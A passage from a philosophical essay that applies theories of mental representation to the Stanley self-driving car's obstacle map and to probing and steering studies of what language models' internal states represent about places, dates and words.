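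Suppose the car scans 1,000 patches of ground. Sixty contain a rock or other solid obstacle, 40 contain tall grass that the car could safely drive through, and 900 are flat. The map shows OBSTACLE for 57 of the solid obstacles, 36 of the grass patches and 9 of the flat patches.

| Candidate | Patches | P(OBSTACLE given candidate) | P(candidate given OBSTACLE) | Average mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
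| Solid obstacle | 60 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.20 bits |
| Height difference over 15 cm | 100 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.37 bits |
| Sensor input that leads to OBSTACLE | 102 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 bits |

The sensor input scores highest on every measure. Light had the same advantage in the case of a face cell, but noise in the brain limited it. Stanley's program adds almost no noise. The same readings with the same time stamps produce the same label, so the right class of inputs predicts the label perfectly. The distality problem is therefore at least as bad for a computer as for a brain.

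We could exclude the sensor input because it is a strange class, whose members may have nothing in common except what the program does with them. The other two candidates are ordinary features of a desert, but the statistical theories select different ones. Average mutual information selects the height difference. Usher's trigger condition selects the solid obstacle, by 95 percent to 93, because the rate for height differences is an average that includes the slightly lower rate for grass.

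The choice determines whether the car makes a mistake about grass. Thrun and colleagues acknowledge that their software couldn't distinguish tall grass from rocks. If OBSTACLE represents a height difference, the label is correct for grass and the car just takes an unnecessary detour, but if it represents a solid obstacle, the label is wrong.

Eliasmith would also consider what later parts of the system do with the label. Stanley's path planner compared possible paths ten times a second and penalized any path that ran over an obstacle. This supports a content such as "don't drive here", which is closer to the solid obstacle than to the height difference. But the planner treats every OBSTACLE cell the same, so its behavior fits "something tall here" just as well if the car's policy is to avoid tall things. To prefer the solid obstacle, we have to say what the detour is for, which brings in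 the builders' purposes.

### Swerving around nothing

The race also produced a clearer error. The stream of laser data stalled repeatedly, usually between miles 22 and 35, for up to 1.1 seconds at a time. The readings then had inaccurate time stamps, and phantom obstacles appeared in the map. These made the car swerve significantly four times, once on an open lake bed with nothing in its way.

OBSTACLE was false on the lake bed whether it represents solid obstacles or height differences, since neither was there. But if it represents a class of sensor inputs, there was no error, because the program responded to its inputs, including their time stamps, as it always does. This is a good reason to want a more distant referent, but it isn't evidence that the statistics provide one.

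The lake bed is a difficult case for Eliasmith's account of error. When lights flashed in sequence in front of the blowfly, the neuron misrepresented real flashes as moving. On the lake bed, the false label depended mainly on the stall in the data stream. It would be odd to say that the label was about the stall and misrepresented it as a rock.

A better answer uses the fact that OBSTACLE is part of a map. The cell's position in the grid determines which patch of ground the label describes. The map therefore misrepresents a particular patch of the lake bed, whatever caused the label. This works for Stanley because the program uses the car's position estimate to connect each cell to a location. But then the map's structure determines the referent on a given occasion, rather than whatever the label depends on most at that moment.

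Tuning made the label far more accurate. If one patch in 100 contains an obstacle and the map detects 95 percent of them, about 93 percent of OBSTACLE labels would be false with false alarms on 12.6 percent of drivable ground. With the tuned rate of 0.002 percent, only about 0.2 percent would be false. The label is still about obstacles in both cases by a forward comparison with drivable ground, just as BEE could be about bees when most of its firings were false.

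The 95 percent is an assumption, because Thrun and colleagues don't report how often the map detected real obstacles. They do report that it labeled about 22 percent of the ground beside the track as an obstacle, but most of that ground was flat.

Researchers could measure the missing rate far more easily in a car than in an animal. Stanley recorded all its data, so its builders could rerun the software on the recordings, change one reading, and see which labels changed with it. They would still have to decide which conditions count, because mutual information depends on how often things occur, and a meadow would contain far more tall grass than the Mojave does.

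### Does Stanley refute Searle?

The best-known semantic argument against strong AI is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass Chinese characters into the room, and the person follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. The replies may be excellent, but the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because a program, like the person, works with the shapes of symbols and not their meanings. In *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning*, Moisl quotes Searle's further conclusion that programs alone can't produce *intentionality*, the property of being about something, and that intentionality requires the causal powers of the brain.

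Stanley seems to be a direct counterexample. Its program works with symbols such as OBSTACLE, but these symbols vary with what is on the road and make the car steer around obstacles. Nobody sat in the car during the race to interpret them. If a brain state can be about the world because of its connections to the world, it is hard to see why a computer's state couldn't be.

In his original paper, Searle imagines putting the person from the Chinese room inside a robot. Some of the characters now come from a television camera, and some of those the person sends out control the robot's motors, but the person doesn't know this. The person still just matches shapes, so Searle thinks the camera and motors add no understanding.

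This reply shows that a part of the robot doesn't know what the symbols are about, but it doesn't follow that they are about nothing. A statistical theory of content doesn't require the parts of a system to know what their signals are about. The blowfly's H1 neuron doesn't know what velocity is, and the neurons that receive its spikes know nothing about stripes or flashes.

A stronger reply for Searle is that Stanley is more than a program. If OBSTACLE gets its meaning from the lasers and the steering, then he was right that a program alone isn't enough. The same program could run on a computer in a basement with made-up inputs, and nothing in its memory would then be about the Mojave. Stanley therefore doesn't refute the claim that *programs alone* lack meaning, but it does count against the broader claim that nothing in a computer can be about the world unless a person interprets it. The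 broader claim is the one that matters for robots, since a robot always includes more than a program.

The case for strong AI also depends on what the term is supposed to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that Searle later moved from understanding to intentionality and consciousness, and that his 1980 argument doesn't directly support this move. A sophisticated robot might have beliefs and desires without understanding any language. By the same reasoning, a cell in Stanley's map could be about a rock even if Stanley had no beliefs or feelings. Showing that Stanley represents obstacles would remove one objection to strong AI, but it wouldn't show that Stanley or any other computer has a mind.

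Luc Steels, who works on robots and language, is more optimistic in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what’s next?*. The *symbol grounding problem* is how the symbols in a machine could be connected to the things they stand for, and Steels holds that it has been solved. He complains that decades of philosophical discussion have done little to clarify it, partly because people confused it with emotional arguments about whether AI is possible.

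But success at a task is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot* (Cohen and Beal, 1999) describes a view on which a system grasps the meaning of its inputs to the extent that it produces the right outputs. On this view, a robot that doesn't bump into walls understands its sensors and its environment. But Stanley's software kept the car near the middle of the road because rocks and fence posts on desert roads are usually at the sides. According to Thrun and colleagues, a car can avoid most obstacles this way without ever detecting them. A robot that only stayed in the middle could rarely hit rocks without having any state that was about rocks. To credit Stanley with such a state, we need to know that the map responded to particular obstacles and that the car steered accordingly, as it did at Beer Bottle Pass.

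### Meaning for the builders and meaning for the car

Dretske distinguished systems whose functions people assign from systems that have functions of their own. A tire gauge has the function of indicating pressure only because people assigned it that function.

Stanley's builders likewise decided that a height difference of a certain size should count as an obstacle, and that the car should avoid it. So a critic can say that OBSTACLE is about obstacles only for the builders.

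The name "obstacle" in the program doesn't determine what the label represents, since the car would drive exactly as before if someone replaced it with "X17" throughout the code. The label also doesn't need a human to read it, as a gauge does, because the path planner uses it. The builders do, however, set the standard of success. An owner who wanted the same car to hit rocks would reverse the planner's penalties, and nothing in the laser map would have to change.

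Someone else supplied the car's standards, but that may not make them any less its own. Evolution supplied the standards for a frog's visual system, and the frog didn't choose them either. Dretske treats the cases differently on the grounds that, in an animal that learns, a state can take control of behavior *because* of what it has indicated to that animal. In a gauge or a thermostat, an engineer noticed what the state indicates and wired it up.

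Engineers mostly assigned the laser map's meaning, but the color model is closer to the animal's case. A particular shade of brown came to influence Stanley's speed because the car had just used its lasers to identify ground of that color in that place as drivable, not because an engineer had told it that the shade meant safe ground. The builders chose the method and the purpose, but the car's encounters with the road determined which colors mattered. Someone who accepts Dretske's distinction should probably say that Stanley's meanings are partly assigned and partly its own.

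### Errors that the car can detect

Mark Bickhard has a stricter requirement. He argues in *Robots and Representations* that a state represents something for a system only if the system itself can detect when the state is wrong. He says most theories define error from the point of view of a designer, user or observer. An entomologist may know that a drone fly isn't a bee, but that doesn't help the predator find out.

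He proposes that representation begins with anticipation. Suppose a robot's memory holds one pointer to a subroutine for moving forward and another to an internal state that should result from running it, such as a reading of "no bump". Neither pointer needs to represent anything, so the account isn't circular. But setting them up implies that moving forward in the robot's environment will lead to that state. If the robot moves forward and ends up in a different state, the implication was false, and the robot has the information that it was false.

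Bickhard gives two reasons why anticipations would be useful. They help a system choose, as when a frog sees both a fly and the shadow of a hawk and has to either flick its tongue or jump into the water. They also make learning possible, since a system can't learn from an error it can't detect. On this view, sensory processing sorts environments into types, which the system can use to set up anticipations, but the sorting alone isn't representation.

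Different parts of Stanley do very differently by this standard. The steering controller does well. It measured the distance *x* between the front wheels and the planned path and corrected the steering 20 times a second. In the basic version, the steering angle is:

steering angle = angle of the path relative to the car + arctan(*k* × *x* / speed)

Here *k* sets how strongly the car reacts. With *k* at 1 per second, a car half a meter off its path at 10 meters per second turns its wheels about 3 degrees more toward the path. The car therefore detects and corrects its departures from the plan. The Kalman filter does something similar when its predicted readings differ from the actual ones.

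The OBSTACLE label does much worse by Bickhard's standard. Of the car's labels, it looks most like a representation of a rock, but by that standard it is one only for the builders. Once two readings passed the test for an obstacle, the software marked the cell and stopped testing it. The car then steered around the cell, so it never found out whether anything was there. When the car swerved on the lake bed, the builders could discover the mistake afterward, but the car couldn't.

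The color model falls in between. When the lasers found drivable ground whose color was unlike any the model had stored, the software detected the mismatch and added the new color. It could therefore correct the mistake of treating drivable ground as undrivable, but it couldn't learn from the opposite mistake, because it used only drivable ground as examples. If the model classified a brown rock as road and the lasers then detected the rock, the car would avoid it, but the model wouldn't learn that this brown was unsafe. The team had also tried a method that learned from undrivable ground. Neither method was clearly better in tests, and they chose the one that didn't need examples of undrivable ground, which can be hard to find on an open lake bed.

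Bickhard's requirement explains how an error can affect the system that makes it, which statistical theories leave out. But it seems too strict as a condition on all representation, because people hold some false beliefs that they will never be able to check, and those beliefs are still about things.

Bickhard's theory also has a version of the distality problem. The anticipated outcome is a state inside the robot, so anything in the environment that produces that state makes the anticipation true. If its bump sensor were stuck on "no bump", the robot could push a rock along without detecting any error. Bickhard accepts that simple creatures such as flatworms don't represent the sources of their inputs. He suggests that the idea of an object comes from a stable network of anticipations. A child can look at a toy block, drop it, chew it or turn it over, and each of these leaves the others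 possible. Stanley had no such network for rocks, since it could do only one thing with them.

### When the robot learns

Many newer robots have no hand-written map. A neural network takes in camera images and outputs steering or arm movements, and no engineer writes a label such as OBSTACLE. To look for such a label in the network, researchers can check whether the activity of some group of units predicts where the rocks are. They can then change that activity and see whether the robot swerves. Stanley's phantom obstacles were roughly an accidental version of the second test, because a false label appeared in the map while the road stayed the same, and the car steered around the supposed obstacle.

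Learning weakens the objection that people assigned the meanings. If a group of units comes to respond to rocks during training, no designer chose those units for that job, and a researcher who calls them "rock units" is making a claim that could be false. The designers still influenced what the units respond to by choosing the training data and what to reward.

It may also weaken Searle's argument. Chalmers (1992) argues in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* that neural networks are less vulnerable to it than traditional programs are. In a traditional program, the rules manipulate the same symbols that are supposed to have meanings, such as OBSTACLE in Stanley. In many neural networks, the rules apply to the numbers for single units, but patterns across many units represent things. Searle's point that the rules ignore meaning then applies to the single units, but what follows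 for the patterns is less clear. This blocks a quick argument that the patterns can't have meanings, though it doesn't show that they do.

Learning doesn't help with distality. The camera image determines the activity of an ordinary network's units as fully as the laser readings determined Stanley's labels, so the units depend on the image at least as much as on any rock.

If a network learns to drive by copying people, its "rock units" might track places that a human driver would avoid, rather than rocks. The two coincide so closely in ordinary driving that recordings of it may not distinguish them. They differed when Stanley was tuned, because the learning program treated the ground on either side of the driver's track as obstacles, although most of it was flat. Stanley's map still didn't come to mean "where the driver didn't go", because the program could adjust only a few thresholds in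 a test about height. A large network has no such restriction. To find out which of the two its units track, researchers would need to check whether the units also respond to flat, empty ground that drivers avoid for some other reason, such as a painted line.

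## Place and time in language models: is the content about the world or the text?

A large language model is a neural network that adjusts its connections to get better at predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of writing. A model that learns only from text has no sensors, unlike a network that learns to drive using a camera. If any of the language model's internal states are about cities, they must have become so through what people wrote.

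Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found a surprising amount of geographic information in the internal states of Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released that year. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as the Caspian Sea and St. Peter's Basilica, and of 37,539 historical figures from the past 3,000 years. Four more sets covered places in the United States, places in New York City, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. They fed each entry to the model and saved its internal state at the last token, which at each layer is a list of several thousand numbers.

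They then trained a *linear probe* on these lists. A linear probe is a weighted sum, much like the one Eliasmith uses to decode eye position from firing rates:

ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the numbers in the model's state, and ŷ is the probe's estimate of a latitude, a longitude or a date. The researchers chose the weights to minimize the squared error on some of the names, with a penalty for large weights, and tested the probe on the others. The score is:

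R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A score of 1 means every estimate is exactly right, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average, ȳ.

| What the probe estimates | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location, United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location, New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
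| Release date, songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Publication date, news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could score well even if the model has no map. If the model's states recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn a typical latitude for each country during its own training, and the map would be in the probe. So they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. In the largest model, leaving the country out raised this share from 7 to 16 percent, where chance would give 50. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself arranges countries in space,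 since it might instead record membership in larger regions.

### Changing the states

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses the information, Gurnee and Tegmark held one unit of the smallest Llama-2 model at a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences giving the dates of a song, a film and a book. Changing the value changed the decade the model predicted for all three.

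In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried something similar with cities in the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They altered the state for a city's name, halfway through the network, so that a probe's estimate moved toward the city's true location or away from it. They then tested how accurately the model identified the city's country. Moving the estimate away cut accuracy almost to zero, but moving it closer raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points.

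Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best. The procedure may also be partly responsible. If the probe's error is squared, each step is proportional to the remaining error, so steps toward the true location shrink while steps away from it grow. After 80 growing steps, the state may be so unlike the model's normal states that the model would fail at any task.

Giving a city the coordinates of a particular wrong place is more informative. Chen and colleagues gave Tokyo's state the coordinates of Buenos Aires, then used a separate classifier to guess the country from the model's last layer. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change its answer. Location seems to make some difference, but other information about Tokyo apparently outweighed it.

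Steering works better for scenes that a prompt describes. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers moved an object within a three-dimensional space in the model's states and then asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the new position in 446 of 600 cases. It matched every time for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 5 of 100 cases for "behind". The paper suggests that "in front of", at 62 percent, is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but that wouldn't explain the result for "behind". In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026), steering also worked on questions about calendar months in Llama-3.1-8B. One kind of vector was effective in the middle layers and another in later ones.

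Other recent results are less favorable. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) describes spatial information in language models as fragmented and only weakly connected to their decisions. Probes reached an R² of at most 0.40 on the paper's tasks, and their performance dropped sharply in the final layers.

These experiments make it likely that models use some of the spatial information that probes find. They don't establish what the information is about, because a state representing the kind of text that usually surrounds a city's name could also affect the model's answer.

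### The map in the words

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much geography can be recovered from word associations alone. A *static word vector* is a list of numbers that summarizes which other words a word tends to appear with. It is the same in every sentence, and no network processes the name. Barenholtz ran Gurnee and Tegmark's tests on such vectors, averaging the word vectors when a name had several words. He also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. The table compares them on the same places and people.

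| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors for the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Some of the clues are easy to understand. The names of places farther east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of places farther west have vectors closer to "UCLA" and "Purdue". A weighted sum of many such clues can estimate a place's longitude, even though none of these words contains one.

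Llama-2 still does better than the word vectors, especially in its typical error, but most of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Always guessing the average location for a place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's estimates and the true latitudes is only 0.35, though that is well above the 0.06 for one set of word vectors. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing the average.

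That last result is compatible with Gurnee and Tegmark's test with missing countries, though it looks worse for the model. A probe trained without examples from France can still use examples from Spain and Germany, but when a whole continent is missing, it has no neighboring examples. Barenholtz also didn't test any Llama model above 7 billion parameters, and larger models may have better maps.

Information that a language model learns from word statistics can also be about the world. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why language models arrange the months in a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and Karkada and colleagues prove that this regularity produces the circle in models of word vectors. The circle remains even if one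 removes every sentence that mentions two months. They explain this by a hidden variable that controls the statistics of many words at once. For months, a natural candidate is the time of year, which also affects how often people mention snow, harvests and school holidays.

This resembles Ryder's idea that a cortical cell represents the common source of its inputs. A city's location helps explain why its name appears near certain rivers, languages and foods, so a Ryder-style theory could count the location as the source the model has found. Word statistics would then be the evidence from which the model learned geography, not a competing candidate for what it represents. But Ryder also requires a mechanism whose function is to find such sources, and it is debatable whether training a network to predict text provides one.

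### What the model's states depend on most

The rule that a state represents whatever it depends on most gives less support to the view that the content is about the world. A city affects a language model only through text, and the prompt determines a trained model's internal states. By the data-processing inequality, those states therefore depend on the text at least as much as on any city.

"The text" needn't mean the city's name, though. Suppose a model reads 1,000 passages, and 80 are about the French capital: 60 call it "Paris" and 20 call it only "the French capital". Another 10 mention Paris, Texas. A state we can call PARIS occurs for all 60 passages that call the capital "Paris", 18 of the 20 that don't, 4 of the 10 that mention Paris, Texas, and no others.

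| Candidate | Information shared with PARIS |
|---|---|
| Whether the passage contains the word "Paris" | 0.25 bits |
| Whether the passage is about the French capital | 0.36 bits |
| Whether the passage is one of those that produce PARIS | 0.41 bits |

In this invented case, the city is a better match than its name, but a mixed class of passages is the best match, just as a mixed class of lights and sounds was for a "dog" state. The city also affects the text through what writers believe about it. If everyone were wrong about when the Eiffel Tower opened, the model would learn the wrong date, and its states would depend on the belief rather than on the tower.

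The probing results also measure a different kind of dependence from the recordings of face cells. Those recordings track how a cell's firing changes as faces appear and disappear. Lyon's latitude doesn't change, so Gurnee and Tegmark instead compare the model's states for thousands of places, each in its actual location. This shows that the states for northern places differ systematically from those for southern ones, but it doesn't directly show that the state for "Lyon" would have been different if Lyon had been somewhere else. It very probably would have been, because people would have written different things about Lyon, but we infer that from what we know about writers, not from the R².

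### Moon rocks, octopuses and cameras

Eliasmith allows that people can represent moon rocks through testimony, without ever having been near one. If he is right, learning only from words doesn't by itself prevent a system from having states that are about something in the world.

But Eliasmith's rule doesn't explain why. A reader's "moon rock" state depends on articles about moon rocks at least as much as on the rocks, so he needs the same extra help as in the case of the dog in the field. The reader also has an advantage over a text-only language model, because most people have seen both the moon and ordinary rocks and can combine what they know about each. The model learned even about ordinary rocks from testimony.

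Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages by undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps the cable. It learns which signals tend to follow which and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but Bender and Koller think it doesn't know what a coconut is.

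One could answer that the octopus is connected to coconuts indirectly, because its states correlate with the word "coconut" and the word correlates with coconuts. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a significant hurdle for this answer. People often talk about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

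This objection may concern the wrong correlation. An article about moon rocks can be good evidence of what they are made of, even though it is no evidence that one is in the room. Similarly, what people write about Lyon depends on where Lyon is, even if they write in Toronto. Testimony can therefore connect a state to a fact without connecting it to a nearby object. But it can't make the state depend more on the fact than on the testimony.

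Images would give a model a second source of information about the same things, just as hearing a dog bark does for a person who also sees it. But some combination of pixels and words would still predict the model's state at least as well as the thing itself does.

The form of the input can nevertheless affect what a model learns. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three recent models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings. Some versions received each location's coordinates as ordinary text, and others received them as a continuous signal in which nearby places have similar values. The text versions were best at recalling descriptions of places from their training data, but the continuous signal led to better descriptions in areas that the training data had left out.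 Before this training, two of the three models scored lower than a description drawn at random from the training set, though the scoring favored any actual listing because it compared the models' wording with that of real listings.

Actions would give the system a way to fail in the world, which neither images nor better coordinates can do. Williams mentions SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to respond to requests such as help with a spilled drink. To clean up the spill, the robot has to find a sponge, and a description that merely resembles what people write about sponges isn't enough. That doesn't make the robot's states depend more on the sponge than on its camera, but it does give a reason to care about the sponge, and the strength of dependence leaves out reasons of that kind.

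### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives statistics a much smaller job than Eliasmith does. On this account, a state *R* of a system represents a feature *z* if it meets four conditions:

1. **Information:** *R* carries some information about *z*.
2. **Exploitability:** the system can exploit that information.
3. **Behavior:** exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to *z*.
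4. **Role:** *R* is part of the mechanism that produces this behavior.

The information condition requires only that the mutual information between *R* and *z* be greater than zero. A state can depend more on light than on a face, or more on text than on a city, and the face and the city still meet the condition. Nearly everything does, so the other conditions have to narrow the candidates.

Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto. Its owner exploits its information about streets when using it to find the way, but not when using it to soak up spilled milk. The resulting behavior is robust if it persists when circumstances change slightly, such as when the owner starts from a different corner. The behavior needn't be successful. Someone who always holds the compass the wrong way around will reliably get lost, but still has a map. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory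 that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink because the owner does nothing related to ink.

To show that language models have representations, Yetman argues against the view that they only look up memorized patterns. One example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They left a quarter of the game tree out of one version's training data. That version still made legal moves 99.98 percent of the time on test games that included the missing part, which a table of memorized games couldn't do.

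In the other case, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples pairing color names with numerical codes, then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when they paired names and codes at random. They then rotated the whole color space, so that every code had a new name but the relations among colors stayed the same. The model scored 36 percent, although it could hardly have memorized those pairs.

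Both results are strong evidence against simple memorization. Yetman grants that success on new inputs doesn't necessarily prove that a system uses representations, and recommends altering internal states to see whether behavior changes appropriately. The evidence about cities is mixed by that standard. Llama-2's states carry plenty of information about location, but in GPT-Neo the shift from Tokyo to Buenos Aires was too weak to change the answer.

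Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text. A feature can be anything, including a property of the input, so a state might meet the conditions for representing both a city's location and the words that usually surround its name. The Othello case doesn't help decide between them, because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas a sentence about Paris doesn't determine the city's location in that way. The model's behavior doesn't settle the question either, because we would have to decide whether answering "France" is behavior related to places or to words, which is the original question.

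### When a match becomes a map

Williams tries to answer that question using *structural correspondence*, the map-like resemblance that Ryder calls isomorphism. Relations among a model's states would mirror relations among the places paired with them. For instance, the states for Lyon and Geneva might be closer together than the states for Lyon and Osaka. The idea is attractive for systems whose only information about places comes from text, because a place doesn't have to cause the state paired with it.

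But such matches are easy to find. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 result by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When they corrected for this, many reported similarities between models disappeared. Chance can't explain Gurnee and Tegmark's scores on new names, but Williams raises the possibility that the model's states match the statistics of place names, and match the places only because those statistics do.

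Williams therefore requires that the model *exploit* its correspondence with the world. Relations among the model's states must affect what it does next, and the model must succeed at its task because those relations match relations in the world. Distances between cells in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but this wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

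There is some evidence for the first part. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that some models answer questions about capital cities by adding a particular vector to their internal state. They took the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. It tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

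The second part depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". Answering "Warsaw" is now a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict what people write.

Williams decides between these descriptions by looking at how training shaped the model. Initial training rewards the model for predicting the next token, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. Many chatbots are then trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide further training of the model. Williams argues that this stage selects against false answers *because* they are false, so the model's task becomes partly to get the facts right.

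This is plausible for most facts, but the Kraków case is a problem for it. Raters who hadn't heard the news would keep approving "Warsaw", so the training rewards what raters believe. Williams could reply that the answers raters approve are usually true, which is why companies pay for their approval. Readers who doubted Millikan's claim that a frog's state is about food, rather than small dark things, will probably doubt this reply too.

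We also can't tell from the task how the model performs it. As Williams points out, a model trained only to predict text might still use a map of the world. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. Conversely, a chatbot trained to tell the truth might rely only on word associations, as long as these are usually right.

### The presupposition problem

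Both Yetman and Williams assume that we can tell when a system is using a state as a representation. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the main theories of representation make this assumption too early. They explain what a state is about by describing a system that already uses its states as representations, so they can't explain how a physical system first comes to have representations. One of Wu's examples is Dretske's account of learning, which explains how a state that indicates birds comes to represent them, but only if the learner already has the machinery for giving the state that job.

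In Wu's view, language models make the problem urgent because they are the first systems to perform so well without clearly having made this transition. High mutual information doesn't show that they have made it, because a system can share a lot of information with something in its environment without having any state that represents it.

Wu distinguishes *statistical encodings*, which summarize patterns in data, from states with three further features. Such a state is directed at a particular thing. Later processing is sensitive to what the state is about, not just to its position among other states. And the state can be wrong in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organization, not just to an observer. Neither the R² for latitude nor the circle of months would show that a model has such a state.

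The point about mutual information is correct, but it divides these theories less than it seems to. Yetman treats information as only one of four conditions, and even Eliasmith wouldn't say that an unused "blue" state means "blue" to an animal. Wu's requirement about later processing is harder to apply, because each step in a network, like each neuron in a brain or each rule in Searle's room, works the same way whatever its inputs are about. We can give the requirement a practical meaning only by finding cases where what a state is about and its statistical position lead to different behavior.

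The requirement about error is as strict as Bickhard's, and a language model that never checks its answers against anything would probably fail it. Bickhard's theory is at least an attempt at what Wu asks for, because it builds representation out of anticipations whose parts don't yet represent anything.

### Evidence that would separate the positions

Places and texts about places match closely, so Barenholtz recommends testing items whose location or date differs from what their names and the surrounding words would suggest, such as a German-speaking village in Peru. If the model's state puts the village near Munich, the model is probably relying on word associations.

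Williams proposes a more direct experiment, using cases where word statistics may favor the wrong city. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's states to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues adjusted only the match with real locations, not the match with text. Williams adds that they scored answers by whether they were true, although their models were trained only to predict text.

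The choice of score strongly affects what researchers can learn about a model's content. Suppose they alter a chatbot's states so that "Australia" leads to "Canberra", and then score its answers by truth. The score will rise whether the states originally stood for capitals or for word associations, because the researchers have put the right answer in. It would be more revealing if a model trained only on text got better at predicting people's actual sentences, mistakes included, after its states came to match the real capitals more closely. That improvement would be hard to explain unless the model used something like a map to make its predictions.

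Researchers could also change Tokyo's location in a model to that of Buenos Aires and check several answers. If the model has a usable map, its answers about the time zone, the season in July and the flight time to Santiago should change together. Altering an association between "Tokyo" and "Japan" might change only its answer about the country. A coordinated change would be good evidence for Yetman's robust behavior and would answer much of Barenholtz's challenge.

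It still wouldn't satisfy someone who applies the highest-dependence rule strictly, because the model would have learned the whole map from text. For that person, the deciding case is the one in which the capital has moved to Kraków and nobody has written about it. A text-only model then has to keep answering "Warsaw", and no experiment on its internal states can make them depend on the move.

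## Single neurons and features in language models: how labels are tested

Gurnee and Tegmark chose a quantity, such as latitude, before probing for it. Someone who doesn't know what a model represents has to start instead with a single unit and find out what makes it active.

Researchers usually start by running a very large collection of texts through the model and picking out the passages that activate the unit most strongly. A person or another language model reads those passages and writes a label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". The researchers then check whether the label predicts where the unit activates in new texts. Finally, they raise or lower the unit's activity and see whether the model's output changes in a way that fits the label.

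Neuroscientists studied face cells in much the same way, but they used pictures instead of texts and changed the cells' activity with electric current. The work is far easier in a model, because researchers can record every unit at once, repeat an input exactly and undo any damage. For *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers raised and then lowered the activity of each of a model's 442,368 neurons, asking "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 percent, the model answered as someone or something other than an AI.

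Stimulating a neuron isn't enough to label it. If doing so makes the model answer as a pirate, the neuron may have something to do with pirates, or the stimulation may have disrupted whatever normally keeps the model in the role of an assistant.

In 2023 a team at OpenAI automated both the labeling of neurons and the testing of those labels on new texts. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of a neuron in GPT-2, then used only that explanation to guess how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of other passages. The team rated each explanation by how closely the guesses matched the neuron's real activity. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 percent.

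### A unit for the Golden Gate Bridge

Suppose a unit fires on 90 percent of texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and on 0.1 percent of all other texts. It sounds like a bridge unit. But suppose also that only one text in 100,000 is about the bridge. Among 100 million texts, 1,000 are about the bridge, and the unit fires on 900 of them. It also fires on 99,999 of the rest. So when it fires, the probability that the text is about the bridge is:

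900 / (900 + 99,999) = 0.009

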